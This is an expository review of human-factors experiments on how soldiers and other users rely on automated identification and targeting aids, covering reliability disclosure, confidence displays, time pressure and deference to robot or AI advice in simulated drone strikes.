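The explanation seems to have made the aid's errors in general look excusable, although students could have used it to decide which advice to doubt, such as a report of a soldier among heavily shaded trees. They learned that shadows could cause errors, but not how often. Telling soldiers that flat batteries cause missing replies might have the same effect. They would have a sensible explanation for the device's failures, but still not know how many of the people who don't reply are on their own side.

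### Telling people the figure

Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) tested the more direct remedy, stating the aid's reliability, as part of the project Bryant describes. Twenty-four participants had to shoot enemies and spare friends in a simulation, both without an aid and with one that imitated the rifle-mounted interrogator. When the aid returned "unknown", the target was an enemy 67 percent of the time in one condition and 80 percent in the other. Every participant worked in both conditions, but the researchers told only half of them the percentages.

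Since a participant might have shot a silent target because of its uniform anyway, the researchers measured reliance by comparing how willing people were to shoot in the different conditions. They used each person's hit rate (enemies shot) and false-alarm rate (friends shot) to calculate sensitivity and response bias, two measures from signal detection theory. Response bias reflects how much evidence a person requires before shooting. Someone who relies on silence should require less evidence from the target's appearance when silence more often means an enemy.

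The theory also gives the best possible bias. Let p be the share of silent targets that are enemies, and let L be the likelihood ratio of the target's appearance (enemy against friend). If both errors are equally costly, a participant should shoot when

L > (1 − p) / p

With equal numbers of enemies and friends and no aid, the cutoff is 1, so the participant should shoot anyone who looks more like an enemy than a friend. If the aid's silence correctly indicates an enemy 67 percent of the time, the cutoff after a silence falls to 0.5. At 80 percent, it falls to 0.25, and the ideal participant shoots even if the target looks three times as typical of a friend as of an enemy.

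"Appropriate reliance" in this calculation can therefore mean shooting people who look friendly. If a wrongful kill is five times as bad as a missed enemy, as in the earlier illustration, both cutoffs rise fivefold, to 2.5 and 1.25, and the participant should shoot only if the target's appearance also points to an enemy. The experiment can show whether people adjust to a stated figure, but whether an army should want soldiers to make that particular adjustment depends on how it weighs the two errors.

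Participants who were told the aid's reliability adjusted their response bias to it more appropriately than those who were not. Bryant reports that participants had difficulty estimating the reliability on their own, which makes sense, since learning it from experience requires remembering each time the aid gave no response and what the target turned out to be.

The ratings help explain how the figure had its effect. Participants who believed the aid was more reliable trusted it more, and those who trusted it more relied on it more, but belief and reliance were not strongly correlated. Bryant takes this as a sign that belief affects reliance through trust, as Lee and See's model would predict. But with only 24 people, a correlation must reach about 0.4 to be statistically significant, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate direct link. The evidence that disclosure changes behaviour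 is stronger, because the researchers controlled who received the figure.

### Putting reliability on the display

A reliability figure given in a briefing helps only while the soldier remembers it and it remains accurate, so the Toronto group studied how the device itself could show its reliability. They first checked whether their simulated aid was similar enough to the prototypes, which users activated differently and which gave feedback in a different form. Bryant reports that these differences affected trust but generally not reliance. Using only a questionnaire would have exaggerated their importance, at least in that task.

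Based on the same work, the group recommended that a manually operated interrogator confirm that it has sent its query. Otherwise, a soldier who presses the button and sees nothing can't tell whether the target failed to respond or the interrogator didn't send the query.

Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson then compared ways of displaying reliability, in work published in full in 2011. One display was a graphic that broke up and dimmed as reliability fell, and another showed reliability as a proportion, like a slice of a pie. They also varied whether reliability appeared as part of the friend-or-unknown signal or separately from it. According to Bryant's summary, participants distinguished enemies from friends better with the degrading graphic, and they relied on the aid more appropriately when reliability was part of the signal.

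Integration has a clear advantage because soldiers don't have to read two displays and combine the information while watching the target. The signal itself shows how reliable it is. It is more surprising that people also got better at telling friends from enemies, because knowing how far to trust the aid's silence should change how readily they shoot, not how well they identify a target by sight. Perhaps the graphic took less attention to read and left more for the target, although the summary doesn't establish this.

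A percentage is more exact than a degrading picture, but it can be harder to understand than a frequency. Gardony and colleagues, reviewing ways to display uncertainty, report that people understand frequencies, such as 1 out of 10, better than percentages, especially if they are not good with numbers. By that reasoning, "10 of the last 50 silent people were ours" should be a better briefing than "silence is 80 percent reliable". It also reminds the soldier that the errors are people on their own side.

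### Confidence that changes from case to case

An operator can't use an aid's overall reliability figure to decide which of its recommendations to reject. For example, the hostile labels of the aid described earlier are right 95 percent of the time over open sea and 65 percent near an air corridor. If firing requires 83 percent confidence, an operator who knows only the 80 percent average should never fire on the label alone, but one who knows both figures can fire over open sea and look for more evidence near the corridor.

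McGuirl and Sarter tested this idea in 2006 with thirty instructor pilots, who each flew 28 approaches in a motion-based simulator. Ice on an aircraft's wings or tail can make it stall, and the right response depends on where the ice is. The aid used a neural network to detect icing and help pilots handle it. Half the pilots knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other half also saw a continually updated display of the aid's confidence in its ability to do the task.

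The pilots with the updated display had significantly fewer icing-related stalls, estimated the aid's accuracy better, and were more likely to reverse their first response when it didn't work. This is some of the best evidence for confidence displays, because the participants were experienced professionals and the outcome was stalls rather than trust ratings.

But the last result also shows how their task differed from a soldier's. A pilot who chooses the wrong response can feel that the aircraft is still handling badly and try the other response. Seeing the aid's confidence change might persuade a soldier to wait before firing, but it can't help once the shot has hit a friend. If the pilots' advantage came largely from correcting early mistakes, less of it would carry over to shooting.

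Two other experiments support telling people when an aid is likely to fail. Fan, Oh and colleagues (2008), in *The influence of agent reliability on trust in human-agent collaboration*, studied 60 command teams, each with one person and two software agents. Many of the agents' failures occurred in recognisable circumstances, and people who knew when to distrust an agent made better decisions about using it. In the other experiment, people worked with a robot that searched for objects. Those who knew what affected its reliability relied on it more when it performed well and less when it performed badly. Raising the stated consequences of missing an object did not change how appropriately they relied on it. No one could die in that experiment, but the result gives little support to the idea that higher stakes alone will make people more discerning.

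These results differ from those of Dzindolet and colleagues, whose explanation raised trust indiscriminately, probably because a warning such as "the agent fails on this kind of task" identifies the cases to reject, while "shadows can look like people" mostly leaves users to work out which cases those are.

### When the stated reliability is wrong

Every experiment in which disclosure helped gave people correct information. Suppose instead that trainers test the interrogator on equal numbers of enemies and friends and tell soldiers that silence means an enemy 80 percent of the time. The soldiers then patrol a village with the 40 civilians in the table, where the true figure is 44 percent (it would be lower with more civilians). If both kinds of error are equally bad, their cutoff should be 1.25, but a soldier who believes the briefing uses 0.25 and will shoot people whose appearance suggests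 they are harmless. A soldier who had heard no figure and treated silence as uninformative would do less harm.

Trainers could instead state how often transponders fail. A failure rate of one in four still holds in the village, but the soldier has to combine it with a guess about what share of the people there are enemies, friends and civilians. In the laboratory, the researchers set those shares.

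In another experiment from the Canadian project, 28 reservists patrolled a simulated village after reading a description that either did or did not mention a general threat. Bryant reports that mentioning the threat did not significantly improve their detection of enemies, but slightly increased how often they misidentified friends or neutral people as hostile.

Even accurate information about an aid's flaw may not be enough for users to correct for it. Bryant and Smith (2011), in *Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification*, gave 24 participants a tracker that showed the positions of friendly soldiers 10 seconds late. A soldier running at 3 metres a second covers 30 metres in that time, so a position that looks empty on the display might well contain a friend. Participants had a strong bias towards engaging even when they knew about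 the delay. Perhaps a delay is harder to use than a reliability percentage, because the user has to work out where every friend could have gone.

Aids that use machine learning usually produce a confidence figure for each case, but that figure can be too high or too low. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li et al., 2024), people relied too much on an overconfident AI and too little on an underconfident one, and had trouble noticing that the confidence was wrong. Help with calibrating their trust made the error easier to notice and reduced over-reliance, but it also made people distrust the AI and reject good advice.

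People may take the wording of a language model's answer as a sign of how confident the model is. In *What large language models know and what people think they know*, Steyvers and colleagues (2025) found that people overestimated the accuracy of the models' answers when they read the standard explanations. Longer explanations increased people's confidence without making the answers more accurate. Rewording the explanations to reflect the model's internal confidence narrowed the gap between perceived and actual accuracy. The study used quiz questions and models that have since been replaced, but a targeting officer who reads a fluent summary could also overestimate its accuracy.

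Attempts to correct users' trust directly have had mixed results. Okamura and Yamada (2020) reported that showing people cues when their trust seemed to need correcting improved calibration. *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025) found that feedback about trust calibration did not make people's use of automated advice more accurate, but greater transparency about the advice did. Fike, Wang and Bashir argue in *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* (2026) that people must keep recalibrating their trust when an aid's performance fluctuates or its advice conflicts with other information. Soldiers can do so only if they can tell that something has changed, and a confidence figure that stays high while the aid gets worse hides the change.

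### From the simulator to the rifle

The case for stating an aid's reliability to soldiers rests on small experiments. The disclosure experiment had groups of 12, and a simple comparison between two groups of that size can reliably detect only a very large difference, about 1.2 standard deviations. Many of the participants in this research were students, and none of the simulations exposed participants to return fire.

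The simulations also tend to make evidence other than the aid's reply clearer than it would be in combat. In an earlier experiment by Bryant and Smith, participants shot more friends when they were unsure whether friends might have a conspicuous feature normally associated with enemies. Coalition operations create this uncertainty because allies may carry unfamiliar equipment. If those allies also lack transponders, the soldier has neither a reply nor a familiar uniform to identify them by.

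*The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability* (2003) came closer to the real task. Twelve soldiers, their vision degraded to different extents, fired live ammunition at targets representing friends and threats, using a rifle-mounted aid that was either 100 or 60 percent reliable. Neither visibility nor the aid's reliability significantly affected how many threat targets they missed, but a study of 12 soldiers could have failed to detect a real effect. The aid also caused no practical increase in their average reaction time, which surprised the researchers. Soldiers may therefore be able to use such an aid without firing later, but this result doesn't show that they also had time to judge how far to trust it.

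## Recommending a shot in seconds: experiments on time pressure

A rifle-mounted interrogator shows whether a transponder replied, and the soldier has to decide what to do. Aids in a command post can also recommend which target to attack and which unit should attack it. In a 2007 experiment, Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman compared aids that organise information with aids that recommend a choice. *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* (Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, 2007) uses the results to argue that designers should automate information gathering and analysis more fully than the decision.

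### An aid that lists and an aid that recommends

The experiment simulated the "sensor-to-shooter" process, which runs from detecting a target to firing at it. One window on the participant's screen showed a map with enemy units in red, friendly battalions in yellow, friendly artillery in green and a friendly headquarters in blue. A second window handled communications. In the third, the participant had to pick the most dangerous enemy unit and choose a friendly unit to engage it.

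The information aid listed possible pairs of enemy and friendly units, with facts such as the distance between them, and left the choice to the participant. Three other aids made recommendations. One ranked all the pairs, another showed the top three, and the last showed only the top one. The recommendations were right 80 percent of the time in one condition and 60 percent in the other.

When the aid was right, participants chose more accurately. Recommendations helped more than information, and a single best choice helped most. Reliable recommendations also made decisions significantly faster. When the aid was wrong, accuracy dropped sharply with all three aids that made recommendations, but not with the information aid. This difference was clearest when the aid was 80 percent reliable.

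Parasuraman and colleagues explain that someone with an information aid must still judge how good each pair is, and can see the data needed to do so. A recommendation already contains that judgement and may hide the data behind it. People may also stop thinking of options that the aid doesn't show. Missing options can't be the whole explanation, though, because the ranked list contained every possible pair and still did harm. Ranking the options was apparently enough to make participants compare them less carefully.

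Over-reliance was worse with the more reliable aid, probably because participants saw its errors less often. A more reliable aid may still lead to fewer bad decisions. Going from 60 to 80 percent reliability halves the number of wrong recommendations, so people follow more of them only if they accept more than twice as large a share.

Whether an aid should recommend at all depends on how much its good advice helps and how much its bad advice hurts. Let r be the share of cases in which the aid is right, G the accuracy that a recommendation adds over plain information when it is right, and L the accuracy that it costs when it is wrong. Recommending improves overall accuracy only if

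r > L / (G + L)

Suppose a right recommendation raises decision accuracy by 5 percentage points compared with the information aid, and a wrong one lowers it by 30. The recommending aid must then be right about 86 percent of the time to match the information aid. At 80 percent, it gains 4 points on average and loses 6. At 90 percent, it gains 4.5 and loses 3. But if people check a 90 percent reliable aid less, so that each wrong recommendation lowers accuracy by 50 points, the average loss rises to 5 and the information aid is better. The formula leaves out speed, which matters if a correct decision can come too late.

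The mistakes in this experiment were also less serious than those at the air-defence console. Every red unit on the map was an enemy, so a participant could attack a less dangerous enemy or choose the wrong artillery unit, but couldn't kill a civilian. An earlier study by Crocoll and Coury (1990) is closer to the identification problem. Their participants identified and engaged aircraft in an air-defence task, with an aid that gave either information about a target's status or a recommended identification. Imperfect advice again did more harm as a recommendation than as status information.

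An information aid protects people only from the software's bad judgements. An operator who reasons carefully from a sensor's wrong altitude reading can still fire at an airliner.

Parasuraman and colleagues conclude that decisions involving lethality call for only moderate automation, with a person taking part in the reasoning and making the final choice. They describe THAAD, an American system for intercepting ballistic missiles, as having relatively high automation of every step through choosing a decision, with a person controlling only its execution. The experiment by Rovira and colleagues suggests that this person will have trouble catching a wrong choice. But THAAD is presumably so automated for speed, and recommendations did save time in the experiment. Rovira and colleagues varied the kind of aid and its reliability but not the time available, so other experiments are needed to show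 the effect of a deadline.

### Why people lean on an aid when they are hurried

In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*, Rice, Keller and colleagues (2009) varied the time available and the reliability of an aid that helped participants look for targets in a simulated drone task. Participants under time pressure depended on the aid more, which improved overall performance when it was highly reliable and worsened performance when it was not. Time pressure seems to have increased reliance in both cases, without helping people judge when to rely on the aid.

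Rice and Keller found that people with plenty of time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid's advice, and did worse than the aid would have done alone. People in a hurry followed the advice and did at least as well as the aid. Rice and colleagues suggest that time pressure could eliminate under-reliance on highly reliable systems. This would be dangerous with a weapon, because most of an accurate aid's hostile labels can still be wrong in peacetime, and hurrying the crew would then make it shoot down more harmless aircraft.

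A deadline can increase reliance on the aid in several ways. Most obviously, following a recommendation is usually quicker than checking it, so an operator with ten seconds may read the aid's label without looking at the flight path.

Stress also narrows what people notice and reduces how much they can hold in mind. An operator might see an aircraft's speed but miss that it is climbing, even though both are on the screen. Deciding whether to trust the aid draws on the same limited attention. *Stress and Motivation on Reliance Decisions With Automation* (2023) argues that competing tasks and time limits leave people with less capacity for that decision, so they are more likely to make it intuitively.

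A third explanation is anchoring, the tendency to start from the first figure or answer one sees and adjust too little from it. Adjusting takes effort, and people in a hurry stop sooner. Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, suggest that an AI's recommendation works as an anchor. They cite a study by Rastogi and colleagues in which people given more time were less inclined to accept the AI's answer when it conflicted with what they knew.

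Relying more on an aid under time pressure can also be sensible. If people do much worse alone when hurried, and the aid does not, its advice deserves more weight. It is hard to distinguish this reasonable shift from a failure to notice bad advice.

### Prescribing medicine against the clock

Swaroop and colleagues tried to measure both effects. Their participants prescribed medicine to imaginary sick aliens by applying logical rules to each alien's symptoms. The AI recommended the best medicine 60 percent of the time, an acceptable but second-best one 20 percent of the time, and a wrong one 20 percent of the time. Some participants saw two timers, one for the whole session and one counting down a recommended 60 seconds for each alien. They could keep working after the 60 seconds were up.

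In the main experiment, 316 participants each worked on puzzles for 20 minutes, either with timers or without them. People who saw the AI's recommendation at the start averaged 76 seconds per puzzle without timers and 41 seconds with them. They accepted 41 percent of second-best or wrong recommendations without timers and 59 percent with them.

Their scores, however, hardly fell. The best medicine earned one point and the second-best half a point. Without AI, the average score was 0.66 untimed and 0.51 with timers. With the recommendation shown first, it was 0.77 untimed and 0.74 with timers. The AI alone would have scored 0.70, which is 0.04 above the unaided average untimed and 0.19 above it with timers, so it was reasonable for people to depend on the AI more when they were timed.

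The measure of over-reliance may also overstate how careless the participants were. About half of the "bad" recommendations were second-best medicines that would still have treated the alien. Accepting one of these to save half a minute is defensible in a game that rewards treating many patients. A targeting officer could make a similar choice between two suitable artillery units, but an officer deciding whether an aircraft is an airliner has no second-best answer to accept.

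An earlier experiment by the same team, with 159 participants, found no significant increase in over-reliance, which was 51 percent without timers and 56 percent with them. Everyone alternated between timed and untimed blocks, and people who had worked with timers kept working quickly after the timers were removed, which would have hidden part of the effect. Crews who drill only at high speed may also keep making hasty decisions when they have time to check, although the team did not test this.

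### Did a 30-second limit triple the acceptance of wrong answers?

The result that looks most widely applicable comes from the Wharton School in Pennsylvania. *There is no battlefield exception to human-centered AI* (Gupta, 2026), an opinion article in a Stanford student newspaper, reports that a 30-second limit roughly tripled the odds of people surrendering to a faulty AI instead of overriding it. Gupta uses the finding to argue that a person who approves an attack may have no real control over it. The odds ratio is in the original paper but is easy to misread.

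Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people questions that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known question of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could consult a chatbot. The researchers had secretly instructed it to give the right answer to some questions and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short explanation.

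In the experiment on time pressure, 228 people had 30 seconds per question and 257 had no limit. The limit did not make people consult the chatbot more; they did so on about half of the questions either way. When they did consult it, they followed its answers at these rates:

| Chatbot's answer | No limit | 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 80.3% | 67.4% |
| Wrong | 74.6% | 72.3% |

People under the time limit did not accept the aid's wrong answers more often. They followed its right answers less often, and this was the larger change, though the difference between the two changes was not statistically significant.

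The threefold increase comes from a separate analysis that pools three experiments. Shaw and Nave took the cases in which someone consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, and sorted them by whether the person followed it, rejected it and answered correctly, or rejected it and answered incorrectly. The approximate shares below are partly worked out from the changes they report.

| What the person did | No limit | 30 seconds |
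|---|---|---|
| Followed the wrong answer | 76% | 80% |
| Rejected it and answered correctly | 18% | 6% |
| Rejected it and answered incorrectly | 6% | 14% |

The odds ratio compares the first row with the second. Without a time limit, the odds of following the chatbot instead of correcting it are about 4 to 1. With the limit they are about 13 to 1, three times as high. But the share of people who followed the wrong answer rose by only about 4 percentage points. Most of the change came from people who rejected the chatbot's answer but failed to find the right one. Some of them may have run out of time, since Shaw and Nave counted a timeout as a wrong answer. Their estimate of the odds ratio, 3.19, is also very uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.03 to 9.88.

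The two analyses seem to count cases differently, because people accepted wrong answers under the time limit 72 percent of the time in one and 80 percent in the other. Neither shows close to a threefold rise in acceptance.

How the result applies to a lethal decision depends on how many options there are. An operator who rejects a wrong "hostile" label and holds fire has made the right decision, even without knowing what the aircraft is. The third row of the table has no equivalent in that case, so the relevant change is the small one in the first row. But in the artillery task, someone could reject a bad pair and choose another bad one. A deadline could then cause the kind of harm that Shaw and Nave found, by leaving people suspicious of the advice but without time to work out anything better.

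More worryingly, about three quarters of people followed wrong answers even without a deadline. In the first experiment, access to the chatbot raised people's confidence by nearly 12 percentage points, even though about half of its answers were wrong. The tempting questions probably contributed to this, because the chatbot often made the same mistake that the person was about to make anyway. An air-defence crew that already expects an attack could be in a similar position when an aid labels an airliner hostile.

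### When people are too hurried to use the advice

The experimental results seem to conflict on whether time pressure increases reliance. Rice and colleagues found that it did, and Swaroop and colleagues found a clear increase in one of two experiments. Shaw and Nave found that people under time pressure accepted wrong answers about as often and right answers less often. Differences in when the advice appears and how long it takes to get may explain part of the conflict.

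In the alien puzzles, the recommendation was on the screen from the start, so following it was the fastest option. Shaw and Nave's participants had to open a chat, ask a question and read the reply while the 30 seconds ran down. Someone who gets the reply with five seconds left may not have time to use it.

Research by Cao and colleagues, summarised by Swaroop and colleagues, fits this explanation. Participants gave their own answer, then saw the AI's and could change theirs. Giving them less time for their first answer did not consistently make them rely more on the AI, but giving them less time to reconsider usually made them rely on it less. People may anchor on their first answer and need time to move away from it.

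Swaroop and colleagues got a slightly different result. When participants had to answer before seeing the AI's recommendation, they accepted bad recommendations slightly more often with timers (44 percent) than without (36 percent). The researchers did not vary the time for the first and second answers separately, so participants may have spent most of it on either one.

A late recommendation could be as much of a problem for a crew as an early one. If it appears at the same time as the contact, the crew may accept it without looking further. If it arrives after the crew has settled on an identification, they may ignore a correct warning that the aircraft is an airliner.

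### What the remedies cost out of ten seconds

Making people answer before they see the advice is also a deliberate way to reduce over-reliance. Buçinca and colleagues tested it in 2021 as one of several "cognitive forcing functions", display features that make people think before accepting an answer. It reduced over-reliance, and cognitive forcing helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than it helped others.

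Answering first also reduced overreliance under time pressure. With timers running, participants in Swaroop and colleagues' main experiment accepted 44 percent of bad recommendations when they had to answer before seeing the recommendation, compared with 59 percent when they saw it first. At those rates, a crew shown the 45 wrong hostile flags in the earlier example would destroy about 20 harmless aircraft instead of 27. But average scores were nearly the same, at 0.76 and 0.74, so answering first did not measurably improve decisions overall. Requiring it could still be worthwhile if a wrongful kill is much worse than a miss.

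The forced answer also increased the time per puzzle from 41 seconds to 55. The extra 14 seconds are more than an entire ten-second budget, although a 41-second puzzle is hardly comparable with a ten-second decision. If a forced answer lengthened that decision by the same proportion, about a third, a crew could fit it into ten seconds only if they could otherwise decide within 7.5. Fogliato and colleagues, in another study that Swaroop and colleagues cite, found no difference in time between the two procedures, so the added time depends on the task.

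For a more detailed estimate, suppose that reading a recommendation takes 1 second, checking the contact's speed, altitude and IFF reply takes 3 seconds, pressing a button takes 1, and reconsidering a first answer takes 2. Suppose also that people read explanations at four words a second. The explanation in the alien puzzles was about nine words long, so reading one of that length would take about 2.25 seconds.

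| Procedure | Assumed time | Left out of 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the recommendation without checking | 2 s | 8 s |
| Read the recommendation, check, decide | 5 s | 5 s |
| The same, with a nine-word explanation | 7.25 s | 2.75 s |
| Check and answer first, then see the recommendation and reconsider | 8 s | 2 s |
| Answer first, and also read the explanation | 10.25 s | none |

On these assumptions, a forced first answer uses 30 percent of the ten seconds and a short explanation uses nearly 23 percent. Either one fits if nothing else needs the operator's attention, but the two together do not. A 40-word explanation would use all ten seconds.

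An explanation can save time if it tells the operator what to check. The message "Hostile: no IFF reply, descending towards ship" lets an operator check two items instead of everything. If that cut the check from 3 seconds to 1, the whole procedure would take 5.25 seconds, hardly more than checking without an explanation. But the operator may then look only at the evidence that misled the aid and miss that the aircraft is in an airline corridor.

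Explanations don't necessarily protect people from an aid's mistakes either. Shaw and Nave's chatbot gave a reason with each wrong answer, and most people who consulted it still accepted the answer. In the experiments on camouflaged soldiers, explaining why an aid makes mistakes raised students' trust in it whether or not that trust was warranted. Swaroop and colleagues showed the same kind of explanation in both of their procedures, so we can't tell from their results whether it helped.

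Designers could save time by requiring operators to answer before seeing the recommendation only when this is likely to help. In an exploratory analysis, Swaroop and colleagues divided participants under time pressure into those who over-relied more and those who over-relied less. On hard puzzles, the first group scored 55 percent when they saw the recommendation immediately and 70 percent when they had to answer first. The second group did not benefit significantly from answering first. People's tendency to over-rely was fairly stable during the session, so trainers might be able to measure it in a simulator. But the display would also have to identify hard cases before the operator did, and an aid that misidentifies an airliner as an attacker with high confidence will not classify the case as hard.

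Shaw and Nave's last experiment tested a remedy that adds no step to the decision. Some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and learned immediately after each question whether they had been right. They rejected 42 percent of the chatbot's wrong answers and followed 92 percent of its right ones, compared with 20 and 88 percent in the control group. Unlike time pressure in Rice and colleagues' experiment, the combination of payment and feedback improved people's ability to tell good advice from bad. A simulator can provide the same immediate feedback before a crew goes on watch. Shaw and Nave did not test whether the improvement lasts once the feedback stops, as it mostly would on a real ship.

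## Who defers to a machine's advice to attack: drone simulation and military cadets

People who approve attacks seldom get the immediate feedback that Shaw and Nave gave their participants. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), a robot advised participants on whether to fire a drone's missile, and they likewise did not learn during the simulation whether they had hit enemies or civilians. The participants did not know that the robot's advice was random.

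### A drone, a robot and random advice

Each participant took a simulated drone to 12 destinations. At each one, eight aerial photographs of buildings appeared for 0.65 seconds each. Every photograph carried either a checkmark, meaning enemies, or a tilde, meaning civilian allies. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember, with no time limit, which symbol it had carried.

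Participants rated their confidence in this first answer from 0 to 100. The robot then gave its opinion, which contradicted the participant at half the destinations, regardless of who was right. Participants answered again and gave a new confidence rating. After a further comment from the robot, they either fired or withdrew.

The researchers tried to make the stakes feel real. Before the task, they showed participants pictures of civilians, including children, and of the destruction after a drone strike. They explained that sparing enemies would also lead to civilian deaths, so a participant could not protect civilians by never firing. When a participant chose to fire, an animation showed the site exploding. Beforehand, the robot told participants that it could make mistakes and that the decisions were theirs.

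In the first experiment, 135 students worked with a life-sized humanoid robot that was either in the room or projected on a screen. In the second, 423 people in the United States took part online.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Robot disagreed: participant changed the identification | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Robot disagreed: decision to fire or withdraw went against the first identification | 61.9% | 66.7% |
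| Robot agreed: participant kept the identification | 98.8% | 97.8% |
| Confidence after the robot agreed | up 16 points | up 16 points |
| Confidence after keeping an answer the robot disputed | down 9 points | down 8 points |

UC Merced's press release, *Study* (2024), reports that about two thirds of people let a robot change their minds. In the paper, people changed their minds in two thirds of their disagreements with the robot. The share of people who did so could be different, because one person could change their mind at some destinations but not others.

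The robot's appearance mattered little. In the first experiment, its physical presence did not measurably affect reversals. In the second, which compared three virtual robots, participants changed their identification in 67.9 percent of disagreements with the humanoid and 68.9 percent with a box-like machine that talked in the same way. When the box-like machine gave its advice only as text, with no face, gestures or conversation, they still changed it in 65.1 percent, about three percentage points below the humanoid.

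Participants' opinions of the robot's intelligence were a better predictor of who would defer. Those who rated it as more intelligent reversed their answers more often, which suggests that they were not just being polite. Those who reversed had also been less confident in their initial answers. In the first experiment, their average initial confidence was 49, compared with 66 for those who did not reverse. The gap was almost the same in the second experiment.

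### How much accuracy the advice cost

According to the press release, participants' first choices were right about 70 percent of the time, but their final choices only about 50 percent. That is a larger drop than one would expect from random advice.

At the half of the destinations where the robot agreed, almost everyone kept their answer, so accuracy stayed at about 70 percent. At the other half, suppose participants reversed a share s of their answers, whether right or wrong. They would lose 0.70s by giving up right answers and gain 0.30s by giving up wrong ones, a net loss of 0.40s. Averaged over all destinations,

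final accuracy = 0.70 − 0.20s

With s at two thirds, final accuracy is about 57 percent. It would fall to 50 percent only if participants gave way every time.

The paper's figures explain the gap. Accuracy fell from 72.1 to 53.8 percent in the first experiment and from 65.0 to 41.3 percent in the second, but the lower figures cover only the cases in which the robot disagreed. The press release's 50 percent is close to the average of those two lower figures. With the cases of agreement included, final accuracy was about 63 percent in the first experiment and 53 percent in the second. The random advice therefore lowered accuracy by about 9 and 12 percentage points, roughly half the drop one would infer from the press release.

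Participants reversed wrong answers more often than right ones, although the formula assumes equal rates. The figures for the first experiment imply that they gave up about 53 percent of their right answers and 72 percent of their wrong ones, so they had some sense of when to doubt themselves.

The second experiment's figures are harder to reconcile. Participants' first answers were 65 percent accurate, and they reversed 67.3 percent of the answers the robot disputed. If they had reversed right and wrong answers equally often, they would have ended up right in about 45 percent of those cases. Holbrook and colleagues report that participants reversed wrong answers more readily, which should have raised the figure above 45 percent, but the published figure is 41.3. The numbers fit only if at least 75 percent of the disputed first answers were correct. The exact loss of accuracy in this experiment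 is therefore uncertain, but the high reversal rate isn't affected.

### Was it a mistake to trust the robot?

Without feedback, participants had no track record to calibrate their trust against, so it is debatable whether "overtrust" is a fair description.

There were only two possible answers, so when the participant and the robot disagreed, one of them was right. If their errors are independent, the participant should switch whenever the robot is more likely to be right. Participants were right about 70 percent of the time, so switching made sense for anyone who thought the robot did better than that. In the second experiment, participants rated the robot's ability at the task at 3.8 out of 5 on average and their own at 2.9, so switching was reasonable given what they believed. Their belief about the robot was false, but they had little chance to find that out during the experiment.

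Holbrook and colleagues suggest that participants might have inferred from the frequent disagreements that the robot was faulty, but this would have been difficult. A robot that was right 90 percent of the time would disagree with a person who was right 70 percent of the time in 34 percent of cases, or about 4 times in 12, compared with 6 times for the random robot. Participants who thought they were only guessing had even less evidence, because a perfect robot would also disagree with a guesser half the time.

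The experiments do show how much people may trust a machine before they have any record of its performance. The robot had claimed only that it could process such images and might be wrong, yet participants usually preferred its answer to their own. A crew that receives a new aid shortly before combat could start with a similar level of trust. It is also worrying that participants became 16 points more confident in their answers when the robot agreed, because its answers were random and its agreement was no evidence that they were right. An officer who treats an aid's agreement as a second opinion could likewise become more confident in a mistaken decision to attack.

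Participants were more reluctant to give up an identification of civilians than one of enemies. In the paper's statistical model, the odds of standing by the first identification in the final decision to fire or withdraw were roughly twice as high when it had been "ally" than when it had been "enemy". Holbrook and colleagues infer that people might be less easily swayed by bad advice to do harm than by bad advice to refrain. An air-defence crew would then resist a machine's false alarms better than its misses. But the participants were not under threat, as such a crew would be.

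These experiments had no human adviser, so they can't show whether people defer to machines more than to other people. Every participant saw the images of dead civilians, so we also can't tell whether the images made them more careful. The photograph came back without its symbol, which left participants no evidence to check, so the experiments did not test for automation bias. Holbrook and colleagues say they did not intend the task to resemble real target identification.

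### Identifying aircraft in nine countries

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes a larger experiment that included human advisers and surveyed roughly 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Respondents looked at aircraft and had to decide from features such as wing and tail shape whether each belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. They practised on five aircraft without a time limit and learned each time whether they were right. In the ten test rounds that followed, they had 10 or 7 seconds to identify a partly hidden aircraft.

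After their first answer, respondents usually received advice from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could then change their answer. The survey described the adviser either as having "undergone extensive testing and training" for the task or as still being tested and trained. Regardless of the description, the researchers randomly made the advice right or wrong. In a control condition, respondents got no advice and could not change their answer.

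Respondents switched their answer in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. Because the advice was random, it should have contradicted their first answer about half the time. Even if every switch followed a contradiction, respondents switched in only about 46 percent of disagreements, compared with 58 and 67 percent in the drone experiments. The tasks differ too much for a strict comparison, but being able to look at the aircraft may have made people more willing to keep their own answer.

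When the survey described the adviser as well tested, respondents changed their answers most often for the human analyst, but when it described the testing as incomplete, they did so more often for the AI. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that people may consider even a half-tested algorithm better than a half-trained analyst.

Respondents advised by an AI switched only about 1.7 percentage points more often when it was described as well tested. Those whose general trust in AI was below the median paid little attention to the description, while those with more trust switched substantially more often for the well-tested AI. A statement about an aid's testing may therefore have little effect on the people who distrust AI most.

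Horowitz and Kahn were mainly interested in what people knew about AI. They combined knowledge, familiarity and experience into an index of "AI background". They predicted that people with no background would be wary, people with a little would be overconfident, and people with a lot would judge the aid properly. This resembles the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate their competence. As predicted, the estimated probability of people changing their answer on an AI's advice rose from 20 percent at the lowest level of background to a peak of 25 percent, then fell to 16 percent at the highest.

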